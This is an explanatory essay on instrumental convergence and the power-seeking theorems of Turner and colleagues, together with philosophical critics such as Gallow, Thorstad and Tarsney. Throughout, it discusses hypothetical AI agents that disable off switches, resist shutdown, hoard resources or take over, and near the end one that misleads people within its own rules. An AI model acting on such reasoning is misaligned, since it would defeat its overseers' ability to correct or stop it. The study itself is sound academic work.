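# Skeptics of power-seeking and instrumental convergence results: what they attack and whether they are right

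## What instrumental convergence says and who disputes it

Instrumental convergence is the claim that certain means are useful for a wide range of final goals, so agents with different goals are likely to pursue them. The usual candidates are staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources. The claim matters in debates about artificial intelligence because, if it is true, a very capable machine might come into conflict with people even if nobody gave it a hostile goal.

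An agent whose only goal is to compute digits of pi can compute more of them with more computers, and none once someone has switched it off. If it can plan, it therefore has reason to acquire computers and to stay switched on, even though its goal mentions neither. The same is true of an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips or to count the grains of sand on a beach. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used all three examples. Bostrom (2012) wrote in *The Superintelligent Will* that such an agent would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate potential threats. He added in a footnote that human beings might be threats and certainly are resources.

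Computing pi is the agent's *final* goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Getting computers is an *instrumental* goal, which it pursues only because doing so helps it achieve another goal. The agent drops an instrumental goal when it stops helping. If the agent's owners were about to replace it with a faster machine built for the same job, the agent would no longer have a reason to stay on.

Most of this literature assumes that such an agent maximises *expected utility*. The agent's goals determine a number, the utility, for each possible outcome. For each plan, the agent multiplies the utility of every outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the plan with the highest total. Suppose the pi machine estimates a one in ten chance that its operators will shut it down tonight, which would prevent it from computing another 50 trillion digits. Its expected loss is 5 trillion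 digits. The machine will disable its off switch if doing so uses computing time that would have produced 2 trillion digits, but not if it uses time that would have produced 8 trillion. In the second case it still has a reason to protect itself, but the digits it would lose by doing so outweigh that reason.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro popularized the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in conference proceedings in February 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Such systems would try to improve themselves, protect their goals and their own existence, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

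In a short talk in March 2008, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro argued that unless its designers are very careful, a chess robot will resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, behaving "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The talk also gave a reason for expecting advanced systems to maximise expected utility. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel for no gain. A system able to inspect and rewrite itself would find and fix preferences that waste resources in this way. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the self-protection argument to the point that a machine built to play good chess plays none while it is off, and so should try to stay on. Omohundro's nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this, but Omohundro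 recalled that some adults at earlier lectures had stood up, red in the face, to object.

Critics usually quote Bostrom's 2012 statement that some instrumental goals are convergent. Attaining them would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued" by many intelligent agents. Several critics dispute the word "implying". The five goals Bostrom named are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like those people feel, and people have no such urge to file a tax return even though doing so is a fairly convergent instrumental goal today.

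Bostrom's 2012 paper contains more qualifications than its reputation suggests. An agent with access to good expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. An agent may also have reason to change its own goals, for instance to make a promise that others can trust. An agent that can't easily gather and use resources may find that acquiring more isn't worth the effort, and the presence of other powerful agents complicates matters in ways Bostrom said nobody yet fully understood. The case for unlimited acquisition is strongest for a superintelligence with mature technology and no serious rivals. Bostrom argued that even if such an agent wanted exactly 32 paperclips, it might go on using resources to recheck that it had made 32, if it had no better use for them.

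In his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom went further, again in guarded terms, writing that we can "begin to see the outlines of an argument" for fearing existential catastrophe as the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

This form of reasoning is much older than AI. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* traces it through several philosophers who wanted to say what people have reason to do without first knowing what they want. John Rawls, for example, built a theory of justice partly on "primary goods", the things a person would want whatever their plan of life. Unlike Bostrom's argument, all the earlier uses in Sharadin's list have happy conclusions, such as reasons to cooperate or to help others.

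### Why the goal could be anything

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. It is meant to answer the objection that nothing clever enough to threaten humanity would care only about digits of pi, as the pi machine does. "Intelligence" here means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which a system can apply to any end. Bostrom borrowed an illustration from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except those that fall on a Tuesday. Parfit called this preference irrational. Even if it is, the man could still be superb at planning, and the thesis concerns only that kind of ability.

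Bostrom allowed some minor exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also noted that the thesis is about what is possible in principle. It leaves open how likely any particular goal is and how hard it would be to give a machine a chosen goal.

Some philosophers reject the thesis anyway. A survey by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes an objection from Müller and Cannon. They accept the thesis for intelligence understood as planning ability, but hold that a machine could threaten humanity only if it had a richer intelligence that included the ability to reflect on its own goals. Such a machine, they argue, would seek ethical coherence and might drop an arbitrary goal. The survey's reply is that many people in history have endangered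 large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way. That seems a fair reply to the claim that danger requires reflection, though it leaves open what a machine that did reflect would want.

Orthogonality alone would make advanced AI look unpredictable, since its goal could be anything. Instrumental convergence is supposed to restore some predictability, because we can guess what an AI will need to reach its goal even if we don't know the goal.

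### Why people wanted theorems

Until the mid-2010s, the case for instrumental convergence rested on examples like the chess robot. Some people found the conclusion obvious, while others found it preposterous or suspected its defenders of reading human ambition into machines. Two researchers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, tried to settle the matter with a model. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, a workshop paper often dated to 2015, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) called the existing arguments "primarily philosophical" and set out to support them mathematically. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, and an agent moves resources among them to bring about the final state it values most. They studied when the agent would leave a region alone, including a region whose condition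 made no difference to its goals. They conceded that readers who already found Omohundro convincing would think the theorems trivial.

The best-known results are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues (2019, published in final form in 2021). The paper opens with the same disagreement between worried researchers and those who attributed the worry to anthropomorphism. To clarify it, Turner and colleagues studied agents that behave in the best possible way for a given reward function, which assigns each state a number for how good it is for the agent. They proved that in many simple environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it best to keep options open.

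Real systems do not behave optimally, so the next two papers tried to model them more realistically. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour and assumed only that changing a decision procedure's settings can redirect its choices from one set of outcomes to another. DeepMind researchers Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, pointed out that the earlier theorems do not immediately imply that a trained agent will seek power, because training shapes which goals it ends up with. They proved that a trained agent would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation, given several simplifying assumptions, including that training picks at random among all the goals that fit the agent's behaviour so far.

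### The critics

Most of the recent critics are philosophers, and their conclusions differ.

- Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that an agent with randomly chosen desires would lean towards only a few kinds of choice, and that these leanings "at best weakly support" the conclusion that superintelligence is likely to end in catastrophe.
- Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, concludes that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish instrumental convergence in a form strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity.
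- Sharadin concludes that two leading philosophical accounts of what it is to "promote" a goal give no support to the frightening version of the thesis, so that on this ground at least "we needn't be scared".
- Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the thesis contains some truth about power but may predict little, because without knowing an agent's goals one often cannot rank its options by how much power they bring.
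- Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject a single item on Bostrom's list, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

In "Instrumental Divergence", Gallow agrees with Bostrom that there is a bias towards goal preservation, but finds no general bias towards acquiring power. Southan, Ward and Semler deny that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. Tarsney offers several definitions of power on which it is, to varying degrees, a convergent goal, and describes the result as a partial vindication of the instrumental convergence thesis. Tarsney also thinks the thesis becomes more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, the case that worried Bostrom most.

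Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "convergent". Gallow calls a choice convergent in a weak sense if a random agent facing *n* options picks it with probability above 1/*n*. Tarsney's informal definition is that a random agent is more likely than not to pursue the goal. The entry *Instrumental convergence* on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI risk write, sets the threshold at about 90 per cent of possible goals. If there are ten options, a choice that random agents make 15 per cent of the time meets Gallow's definition but not the other two.

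Tarsney observes that Gallow and Thorstad mainly show that nobody has supported the claims they dispute, rather than showing that the claims are false.

### Four targets

It is easy to refute one claim in this debate and believe that one has refuted another. Four of them are worth keeping apart:

- What someone proved. Turner and colleagues proved a statement about idealised agents in environments with certain symmetries.
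- What the authors said it meant. They wrote that they "make no claims about when large-scale AI power-seeking behavior could become plausible", and left the step from ideal agents to trained ones to future work. They also conjectured that agents that care enough about the future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.
- What people said elsewhere that it proved. Such retellings tend to be shorter than the theorem, and authors produce them too. In the abstract of their 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli summarise the earlier result as covering most reward functions "in fully observable environments", with no mention of the symmetries.
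- The further argument that AI will cause a catastrophe. Tarsney lists what it needs besides convergence: that developers cannot be confident, before deployment, of having trained the tendency out, and that a superhuman agent which values power would be catastrophic for humanity.

Thorstad disputes the use of Turner's proofs to support the argument for catastrophe, not the proofs themselves. Even if Southan, Ward and Semler are entirely right about goal preservation, that would not refute any of the theorems about shutdown. And a fatal error in those theorems would not weaken Omohundro's 2008 argument that a chess robot has reason to stay switched on.

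## What the power-seeking theorems prove

The theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* are about agents in a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of decision-making. At each step the agent is in one state, receives that state's reward, and chooses an action. The action determines the next state, or the probabilities of several possible next states.

A very small world illustrates most of what the theorems do. The agent starts in a state with two actions. One leads to an end state, A. The other leads to a junction, from which the agent can go to either of two other end states, C or D. The agent can never turn back, and it stays forever in whichever end state it reaches.

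The *discount rate*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. If γ is 0.9, an agent that goes to A and stays there makes one visit to the start and 9 discounted visits to A (0.9 plus 0.81 plus 0.729, and so on forever). An agent that goes to C makes one visit to the start, 0.9 of a visit to the junction and 8.1 visits to C. The value of a route is the sum of each state's discounted visits times its reward. If A has a reward of 2, C has a reward of 3 and the other states have none, the route to A is worth 18 and the route to C is worth 24.3. If C's reward were only 2.1, its route would be worth 17.01 and the agent would do better at A, which it reaches a step sooner. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that achieves the highest total.

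Turner and colleagues treat these lists of discounted visits as the agent's options. The agent has two lists at the junction, one for C and one for D, but only one at A. The theorems compare these sets of lists before anyone assigns rewards.

### POWER

The paper's measure of how well placed an agent is in state *s* is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward at *s*. V(s) is the total reward an optimal agent would collect starting from *s*. E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The factor in front converts the total, which would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1, into something like a reward per step.

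At A, the agent can only stay at A, so the formula reduces to A's reward. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, that reward averages 1/2. At the junction, the agent picks the better of C and D, and the better of two such draws averages 2/3. At the start, a very patient agent can choose among all three end states, so its POWER there is close to 3/4.

Turner and colleagues based their measure of power on the philosophical view that it is the ability to achieve a range of goals. The formula has no term for other people. It also assumes an agent that always finds the best policy, which can give odd results. For example, some policy has you pick the winning lottery ticket, so by this measure you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues point this out in an appendix and define a variant for agents limited to the policies they know how to find.

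A bigger difficulty is that POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the distribution contains only one function, which gives a reward of 1 at A and 0 everywhere else, then A has a POWER of 1 and the junction has a POWER of 0. Showing that the junction is more powerful in general requires a comparison that doesn't depend on choosing a convenient distribution.

### Orbits and "most"

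The paper's solution is to take any reward function and look at every rearrangement of it. Put rewards of 1, 2 and 3 on the three end states and suppose γ is close to 1, so that the rewards at the start and the junction hardly matter. There are six arrangements:

| A | C | D | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Junction |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Junction |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Junction |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Junction |
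| 3 | 1 | 2 | A |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | A |

The junction is best in four of the six. The set of all rearrangements of a reward function is its *orbit*. (Strictly, the orbit also shuffles the rewards at the start and the junction. With five different rewards and a patient enough agent, the junction's share is still two-thirds.)

The proof works by swapping the rewards of A and C. If A, C and D have rewards 3, 1 and 2, A is best, but after the swap the rewards are 1, 3 and 2, and the junction is best. The swap turns every arrangement that favours A into one that favours the junction, and it never turns two different arrangements into the same one. So the arrangements favouring A can't outnumber those favouring the junction, whatever the three numbers are, and the junction's share is at least half. Its actual share is higher here because the junction is also best in the two arrangements where D is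 best, which the argument doesn't use.

In the theorems, "most" means that in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour the first option as strictly favour the second. Ties count for neither side, so a reward function that gives every state the same reward satisfies the definition trivially. Turner and colleagues extend the definition to distributions over reward functions by applying the same shuffle of rewards among states to every function in the distribution.

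The paper also states that the results cover cases where we know exactly which reward function the agent has. This is true but easy to misread. An agent with rewards 3, 1, 2 goes to A, and no theorem predicts otherwise. The theorem covers that agent's orbit, and most of the orbit's other members would go to the junction. The counting also gives every member equal weight, and a footnote concedes that some may be more likely than others to occur in practice.

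### The two main results

The first result holds at every discount rate. If renaming some states turns every option at one state into an option at another, the second state has at least as much POWER as the first on most reward functions. Under a companion result, an action that opens up a copy of everything another action opens up tends to bring more POWER and tends to be optimal. The claim about POWER requires that the agent cannot return after taking the action with fewer options. The claim about optimality requires that the agent can enter the regions the two actions lead to only by taking one of those actions from its current state. In Thorstad's simplified restatement, the two actions lead into regions that the agent will not otherwise reach.

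The copy has to be exact, including the timing. The three-end-state world fails this test because the agent reaches A in one step and C in two, and no renaming can turn "A from the first step onwards" into "the junction, then C". If we put a corridor between the start and A, the world passes, because renaming the corridor as the junction and A as C turns one route into the other. This small change decides whether the theorem applies, and its own authors call the symmetries it needs "hard-to-satisfy".

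The second result avoids the problem of timing by considering only an agent with unlimited patience, which maximises its average reward per step over an endless future. That average depends only on the pattern the agent finally settles into, either resting in one state or going round a cycle. Suppose one set of these patterns contains a copy of another, and neither set shares a state with any worthwhile pattern left out of the comparison. Then, for most reward functions, the optimal agent is at least as likely to end up in the larger set. This covers the three-end-state world without a corridor, because C and D together contain a copy of A.

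Turner and colleagues extend the result about where agents end up to what they do first. They consider a state where two actions lead to completely separate sets of final patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. In such a state, the action leading to the larger set tends both to be optimal and to bring more POWER. The start state in the example meets these conditions.

The size of the effect depends a good deal on the agent's patience. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the junction is the best first move with probability 1/2 + γ/6. An agent with no patience (γ = 0) compares only the rewards at A and at the junction, and is equally likely to prefer either. The probability approaches two-thirds only as γ approaches 1.

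### Why shutdown comes out badly

In these models, shutdown is usually a state that leads only to itself, like A, so an agent that enters it has one possible future. If the agent could instead come to rest in any of 99 other states, and all 100 states have different rewards, shutdown is the best place to rest in only 1% of the ways to assign those rewards to the states.

Turner and colleagues proved more generally that agents that maximise average reward tend not to end up in any given resting state. For most states, that's a weak conclusion. A robot that can stand anywhere in a room probably won't settle on one particular floor tile, but it may still roll across that tile on its way somewhere else. The conclusion is stronger for shutdown because an agent that enters shutdown stays there, so an agent that tends not to end up shut down also tends not to enter shutdown at all. This follows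 from shutdown being permanent and only one of many places the agent could end up, since the model includes no survival instinct or fear of death.

The paper's larger example is Pac-Man, with the usual rules but without the usual score. When a ghost catches the player, the game stops on a screen showing the final layout. Walking into a ghost immediately leads to one such screen, while staying alive keeps thousands within reach, so for most reward functions it is best not to die immediately.

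The word "immediately" matters because different deaths leave different final screens, so many of the patterns that the player keeps within reach are themselves later deaths. An agent that gets the most reward from one particular game-over screen will avoid this ghost and look for another. The same applies to shutdown. Suppose a modeller gives every resting state of a robot a switched-off twin, with the same layout but the power off. Then half of all arrangements put the highest reward on a state where the robot is off. Under the theorems, the robot would still tend to avoid being switched off right now, but it would no longer tend to stay on forever.

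### Where the theorems do not apply

After the paper's 2021 revision, Turner and some readers argued in online forums about how widely the theorems apply. One objection was that in some worlds, most optimal agents immediately leave the position with the most POWER. An example is a car on a one-way street with five places to stop. The driver can stay at any of them forever or drive on, and the fifth is a dead end representing shutdown. If rewards are random and the driver is patient, POWER is highest at the first place (5/6, the average of the best of five draws) and falls with every move. But the first place has the highest reward for only a fifth of drivers, so the other four-fifths should leave it immediately, even though they lose POWER.

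Turner accepted the example and agreed that the paper should have stated the fork condition. The example violates that condition because a driver who waits can still reach everything that lies ahead. The theorem about final patterns still gives the right answer, since only a fifth of drivers end up at the dead end. The current version describes the fork, and an appendix gives an example in which the action leading to more POWER (3/4 against 2/3) is optimal only a third of the time. One layout with those numbers has a waiting room, where the agent can stay forever or walk on to a junction with two end states, and a second road that goes directly to the junction. The waiting room leaves more options open, but only an agent that wants to stay there has a reason to visit it. The claim in the paper's title is therefore false in some environments, so it isn't a tautology.

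Actions that the agent can undo cause a related problem. If the original example had a road back from the junction to the start, going to the junction would no longer rule out A, the two sets of final patterns would overlap, and the start would no longer be a fork. The junction may well still be the best first move in most arrangements, but the fork argument wouldn't guarantee it. The paper also proves that if an agent can move between two states in one step each way, their POWER can differ by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, that is at most 0.01. A patient agent therefore gains almost no POWER by picking up a tool that it could just as easily pick up tomorrow. Only choices that are hard to reverse make a large difference, which is one reason shutdown features so heavily in the paper.

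A third dispute was about an example with a robot in a room with a vase. An earlier version of the paper suggested that optimal agents tend to avoid breaking the vase. The objection was that every reward function favouring an intact vase has a mirror image favouring a broken one. Turner replied that the intended claim was about breaking the vase immediately, because an agent can break an intact vase later but can't restore a broken one. The current version adds the word "immediately". Both sides were right about the claim they had in mind, but the amended claim is much weaker than the original.

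The most damaging objection is that small differences in probability can stop the theorems from applying. The definitions allow for random environments, and Turner and colleagues write that their theorems apply to them. But the exact copy has to match every probability as well as every state. Suppose that an agent leaving the junction for C arrives there nine times in ten and otherwise ends up at D, while an agent leaving for D arrives there nine times in ten and otherwise ends up at C. The agent can still reach A for certain. Renaming states cannot turn a certain outcome into one with a nine-in-ten chance, so neither main result covers the choice.

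The conclusion can also fail, since a one-in-ten chance of missing a turn is enough to make "most of every orbit" false. One example has rewards of 0, 9.5 and 10 on the three end states. If A's reward is 9.5, the junction offers at best a nine-in-ten chance of 10 and otherwise 0, which is worth 9, so the agent should go to A. It should also go to A whenever A's reward is 10, so A is best in four of the six arrangements. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the junction is still best in four of the six.

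Turner thought this was not a serious problem, because environments that almost have the right symmetries should almost obey the theorems. The example supports this when rewards are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, since the junction is still best about 63 per cent of the time, down from 67. But the guarantee for every orbit is lost, and that guarantee made the result independent of any particular distribution of reward functions. The same problem arises in Pac-Man if a ghost moves at random, because the player can then be certain of a particular final screen only by dying at once. The current version of the paper acknowledges that irregular randomness can make the conditions hard to meet, and leaves near-symmetries to future work.

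A last objection was that the result depends on what counts as a state. Take any environment and add a log that records every action the agent chooses, even after shutdown. Each sequence of actions now leads to a different state, even if the actions change nothing but the log. Being shut down leaves as many distinct futures as staying on, and for rewards spread evenly over these states the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears. Turner agreed, but thought the log artificial because it would keep recording the choices of an agent that had been blown up. Turner also pointed out that the original reward functions, which ignore the log, still favour avoiding shutdown. They are a small and unusual group among all the functions that could depend on the log. This seems right, but it means that somebody has to decide which differences between states a goal could be about before the counting starts.

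A complaint about presentation underlay these disputes. One critic counted about 19 definitions needed to follow the theorems and found no simple description of the environments they cover. Turner agreed that the explanation could be clearer but denied that this class of environments was uninteresting, arguing that the theorems kept giving sensible answers in environments Turner wanted to think about. Judging by what changed, the critics were largely right about the paper's scope, though they found no error in the proofs.

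### Agents that do not behave optimally

The assumption of optimal behaviour can change which choice leaves an agent with more options. An appendix to the 2021 paper describes a world with ten to the power of ten to the power of ten actions. Going left makes two end states easy to reach, while going right makes one easy to reach and two more reachable by only one action each. An optimal agent has more options on the right, but a real learner that tries actions at random would never find those two states, so it does better going left.

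The 2022 paper by Turner and Tadepalli does not assume that agents act optimally. A decision procedure's settings, or *parameters*, might be a reward function or anything else that shapes its choices. Roughly, a procedure is *retargetable* from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one if, whenever its parameters make it favour the smaller set, some rearrangement of them would make it favour the larger. The swap argument then works as before, with parameters in place of rewards.

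Suppose a clumsy agent in the three-end-state world reaches its best end state 80 per cent of the time and each of the other two 10 per cent of the time. With rewards 3, 1, 2 it will probably end up at A. If the rewards of A and C are swapped, it will probably end up at C. So in four of the six arrangements it is more likely to end up beyond the junction than at A, as the optimal agent is. The same is true of a perverse agent that looks for the *lowest* reward, because A has the lowest reward in only two arrangements. An agent that picks an end state blindly lands beyond the junction two times in three. None of these agents needs to be clever, and only the clumsy one is trying to get a high reward. The tendency arises because more end states lie beyond the junction and each agent's way of choosing can lead to any of them.

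A machine built to turn towards A whatever its settings isn't retargetable. Neither is a learner that can't discover C and D, however much reward they carry. The question about a real system is then how easily a change of settings would redirect it, which can be investigated. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner 2022), a doctoral dissertation that includes both papers, argues that useful training processes often are retargetable. This is plausible because developers want a method they can use for many different tasks. But the swaps require being able to exchange any outcome for any other, which is not quite the same as being able to use a method for different tasks.

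The 2022 paper also strengthened the original bound. The main illustration in the 2021 paper has four states in which an agent can stay forever, one of which is shutdown. The first theorems showed that avoiding shutdown is best for at least half of each orbit. The new bound is three-quarters, because for each arrangement of rewards that favours shutdown, there are three others that give shutdown's reward to one of the alternative states instead. With *n* alternatives, the same reasoning gives a bound of *n*/(*n* + 1). Turner and Tadepalli suggest that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

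### Training, other agents and the amount of POWER

A count of one in a million measures how rare certain reward functions are among all the rearrangements, not among the goals that training would produce. Developers don't choose a rearrangement at random. Turner and colleagues accept this. They write that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and add that it may still be hard to find one without bad incentives. Retargetability doesn't establish how rare these reward functions would be in training either, because it describes what a procedure would do under other settings and leaves open which settings people will choose.

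The theorems also leave out other agents. In a Markov decision process, a person who controls the off switch can appear only as part of the rules for moving between states. That person can't bargain with the agent, learn its habits or build a rival machine. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

The theorems also don't show how much POWER an agent will seek. They compare only the available actions, and one action seeks more POWER than another if the state it leads to has at least as much POWER on average. In the three-end-state world, a patient agent starts with a POWER of about 3/4. The power-seeking choice is to go to the junction, where its POWER is 2/3, and it then moves to C or D, where its POWER is 1/2. Its POWER falls at every step, but would have fallen faster if it had gone to A.

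## From useful for most goals to likely to be pursued

Bostrom's much-quoted sentence contains two claims, joined by the word "implying", and Gallow names each one. The *convergent instrumental value thesis* is that a superintelligent agent would probably find resources, technology, power and so on useful. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that it would probably be rational for the agent to pursue them.

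Gallow thinks it is a mistake to infer that an agent will probably pursue something because it is useful for most goals. A billion dollars might help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because the money isn't worth the time it would take and the attempt could fail. The pi machine left its off switch alone for a similar reason when disabling it would have meant giving up too many digits.

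To predict what an AI will do, we need to know whether it is likely to pursue power, not only whether power would be useful to it. The claim about usefulness is easier to defend, partly because some definitions of "power" make it true automatically. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then more power is useful to everyone. Gallow points out that birthday candles are also useful to everyone if they can be had without giving anything up, yet nobody expects superintelligent robots to stockpile them.

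The phrase "will be incentivised" can mean either that an agent would benefit from having something or that pursuing it would be rational once the agent has weighed the drawbacks. Gallow complains that people establish the first, which is easier to show, and then draw conclusions that need the second. Gallow calls this a motte-and-bailey. Tarsney quotes an earlier report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, according to which agents with problematic objectives "will generally have incentives, other things equal, to gain and maintain forms of power". That claim is hard to dispute, but what an agent does also depends on those other things, which are rarely equal.

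### Do the costs fall as capability rises?

A natural reply, which Gallow reports hearing in conversation, is that becoming a billionaire has high costs for Gallow but might have low costs for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want. Assuming that the costs are low therefore means assuming something about the agent's desires, and people who accept the orthogonality thesis should be wary of doing that without empirical evidence.

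This seems right when an agent dislikes something about the pursuit itself. An agent that hates owning things won't hate it less because it is more intelligent. But Gallow's own reasons for not pursuing a billion dollars were lost time and the risk of failure, and greater ability reduces both, whatever the agent's goal is. Building a data centre takes time away from that goal, but an agent that can build one in a week loses less time than an agent that needs a year. A better chance of success also makes the attempt more attractive to any agent that would gain by succeeding.

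We do need to know whether an agent would gain anything by acquiring resources. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would only delay the milk, so even a five-minute detour to do so isn't worthwhile. As resources take less time and effort to acquire, acquiring them becomes worthwhile for more goals, but not necessarily for most.

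Tarsney has the best formal defence of the step from usefulness to pursuit. Suppose an agent can stay where it is or gamble on reaching a more powerful position, with a probability *p* of ending up with something bad instead. Staying has an expected utility of U, the more powerful position W, and the bad outcome L. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − *p*)W + *p*L is greater than U, which means that

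*p* < (W − U)/(W − L)

In Tarsney's most demanding sense of "more powerful", the new position expands, in every direction, the range of probabilities the agent can give to outcomes. Tarsney proves that W is then greater than U for every expected-utility maximiser that isn't indifferent between all outcomes. So every such agent will take *some* risk to get there, whatever its particular goals.

How much risk the agent will accept to gain power depends on how much better power is than staying. Suppose failure is worth 0. If staying is worth 0.80 and power 0.84, the agent will accept a risk of failure of up to about 5 per cent. If staying is worth 0.30 and power 0.90, it will accept up to about 67 per cent. Tarsney also admits that real agents will rarely if ever face a choice this clean, because almost every real action rules out some option that another action would have left open.

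### From pursuit to catastrophe

Thorstad splits Bostrom's sentence where Gallow does, then adds a third claim. *Goal Realization* is the claim that some means would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those means. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the claim that those agents would pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad observes that several later definitions of instrumental convergence, including the one in the survey by Bales and colleagues, include only Goal Realization. Accepting such a definition therefore doesn't commit anyone to a claim about how agents behave.

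Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow, even with a guarantee of getting away with it. This goes further than the example of the billionaire, because the guarantee removes the risk of failure and most of the effort. Thorstad would still refuse out of concern for other people, fairness and the rule of law, and greater capability doesn't weaken those reasons.

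Whether pursuing power leads to catastrophe depends on how much power an agent would pursue. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, which is a mild form of pursuing money. Far fewer people seek great power at serious expense to others, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing.

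These examples show that agents don't always pursue what would be useful to them, but it is less clear what they show about AI. Thorstad says that agents have several goals and aren't always willing to sacrifice the rest for one of them. But an agent that wants digits of pi, paperclips and a count of the sand on a beach also has several goals, and none of them gives it a reason not to rob a bank. Thorstad doesn't rob banks because doing so would frustrate particular goals, and an AI may or may not have goals like these.

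Tarsney considers agents that might simply dislike seeking power. If we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, Tarsney suggests, this aversion is no more likely than an attraction. The two possibilities would then roughly cancel out, and the usefulness of power might still make agents more likely to seek it than avoid it. On this view, such aversions make individual agents harder to predict but don't remove the general tendency. But the argument works only for an agent we know nothing about, and Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of actual AI systems will be anything like random.

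Applying the human examples to AI therefore takes further argument, and so does assuming that an AI would lack scruples. Thorstad does establish that people who predict catastrophe have to say something about the AI's other goals.

### When taking power would be rational

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith tries to say what else has to be shown. Carlsmith still thinks AI might take power from humanity, but concedes that people often leave instrumental convergence "too amorphous", as Carlsmith's own earlier work did. It isn't enough that some part of an AI's motivation favours power. Three sets of conditions have to hold for the AI to "go rogue", which roughly means to seek power in ways its developers didn't intend.

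- **Agency.** The AI makes plans, compares them, and acts on the one it chooses for long enough to carry it out. Taking power is among the plans it considers.
- **Motivation.** It cares about some outcome in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack into extra computers, however useful they would be.
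- **Incentives.** Taking power is better, all things considered, than the best alternative.

Carlsmith expects AI systems to meet the agency and motivation conditions, or something close to them, by default. Companies want AI that can run a business or carry out a week-long project, and such a system already makes plans and pursues results. Carlsmith finds the argument about incentives much less clear, even for a superintelligent agent.

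Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could try to steal about 10 million dollars by hacking into her company's payment system. Her decision depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how likely she is to succeed. Carlsmith doesn't assume that agents do exact sums, but made-up numbers can show how these factors combine. Say her ordinary life is worth 40 to her, the money and a life on the run are worth 90, her scruples reduce that by 30, and failure is worth −60. At even odds, attempting the theft is worth 0, which is less than 40, so she doesn't try it. At a 95 per cent chance of success, it is worth 54, so she does.

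If her scruples reduced the value of the theft by 60 instead of 30, it would be worth at most 30 to her, and no improvement in the odds would tempt her. This is Thorstad's position on banks. But if she found a way to take the money that hardly felt like stealing, so that her scruples reduced the value by only 10, the theft would be worth 73 at 95 per cent odds.

As Carlsmith reconstructs the traditional case for worry, much of the older literature assumed an AI with what Bostrom called a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world completely. If the AI can take over very easily and in many different ways, it has little reason to fear failure. It can also look for a route that its scruples allow. An AI with a firm rule against lying, for example, might find a way to mislead people that doesn't count as lying by its own definition. It then needs to see only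 *some* benefit in having taken over, compared with its best alternative, and even quite weak instrumental convergence can supply that.

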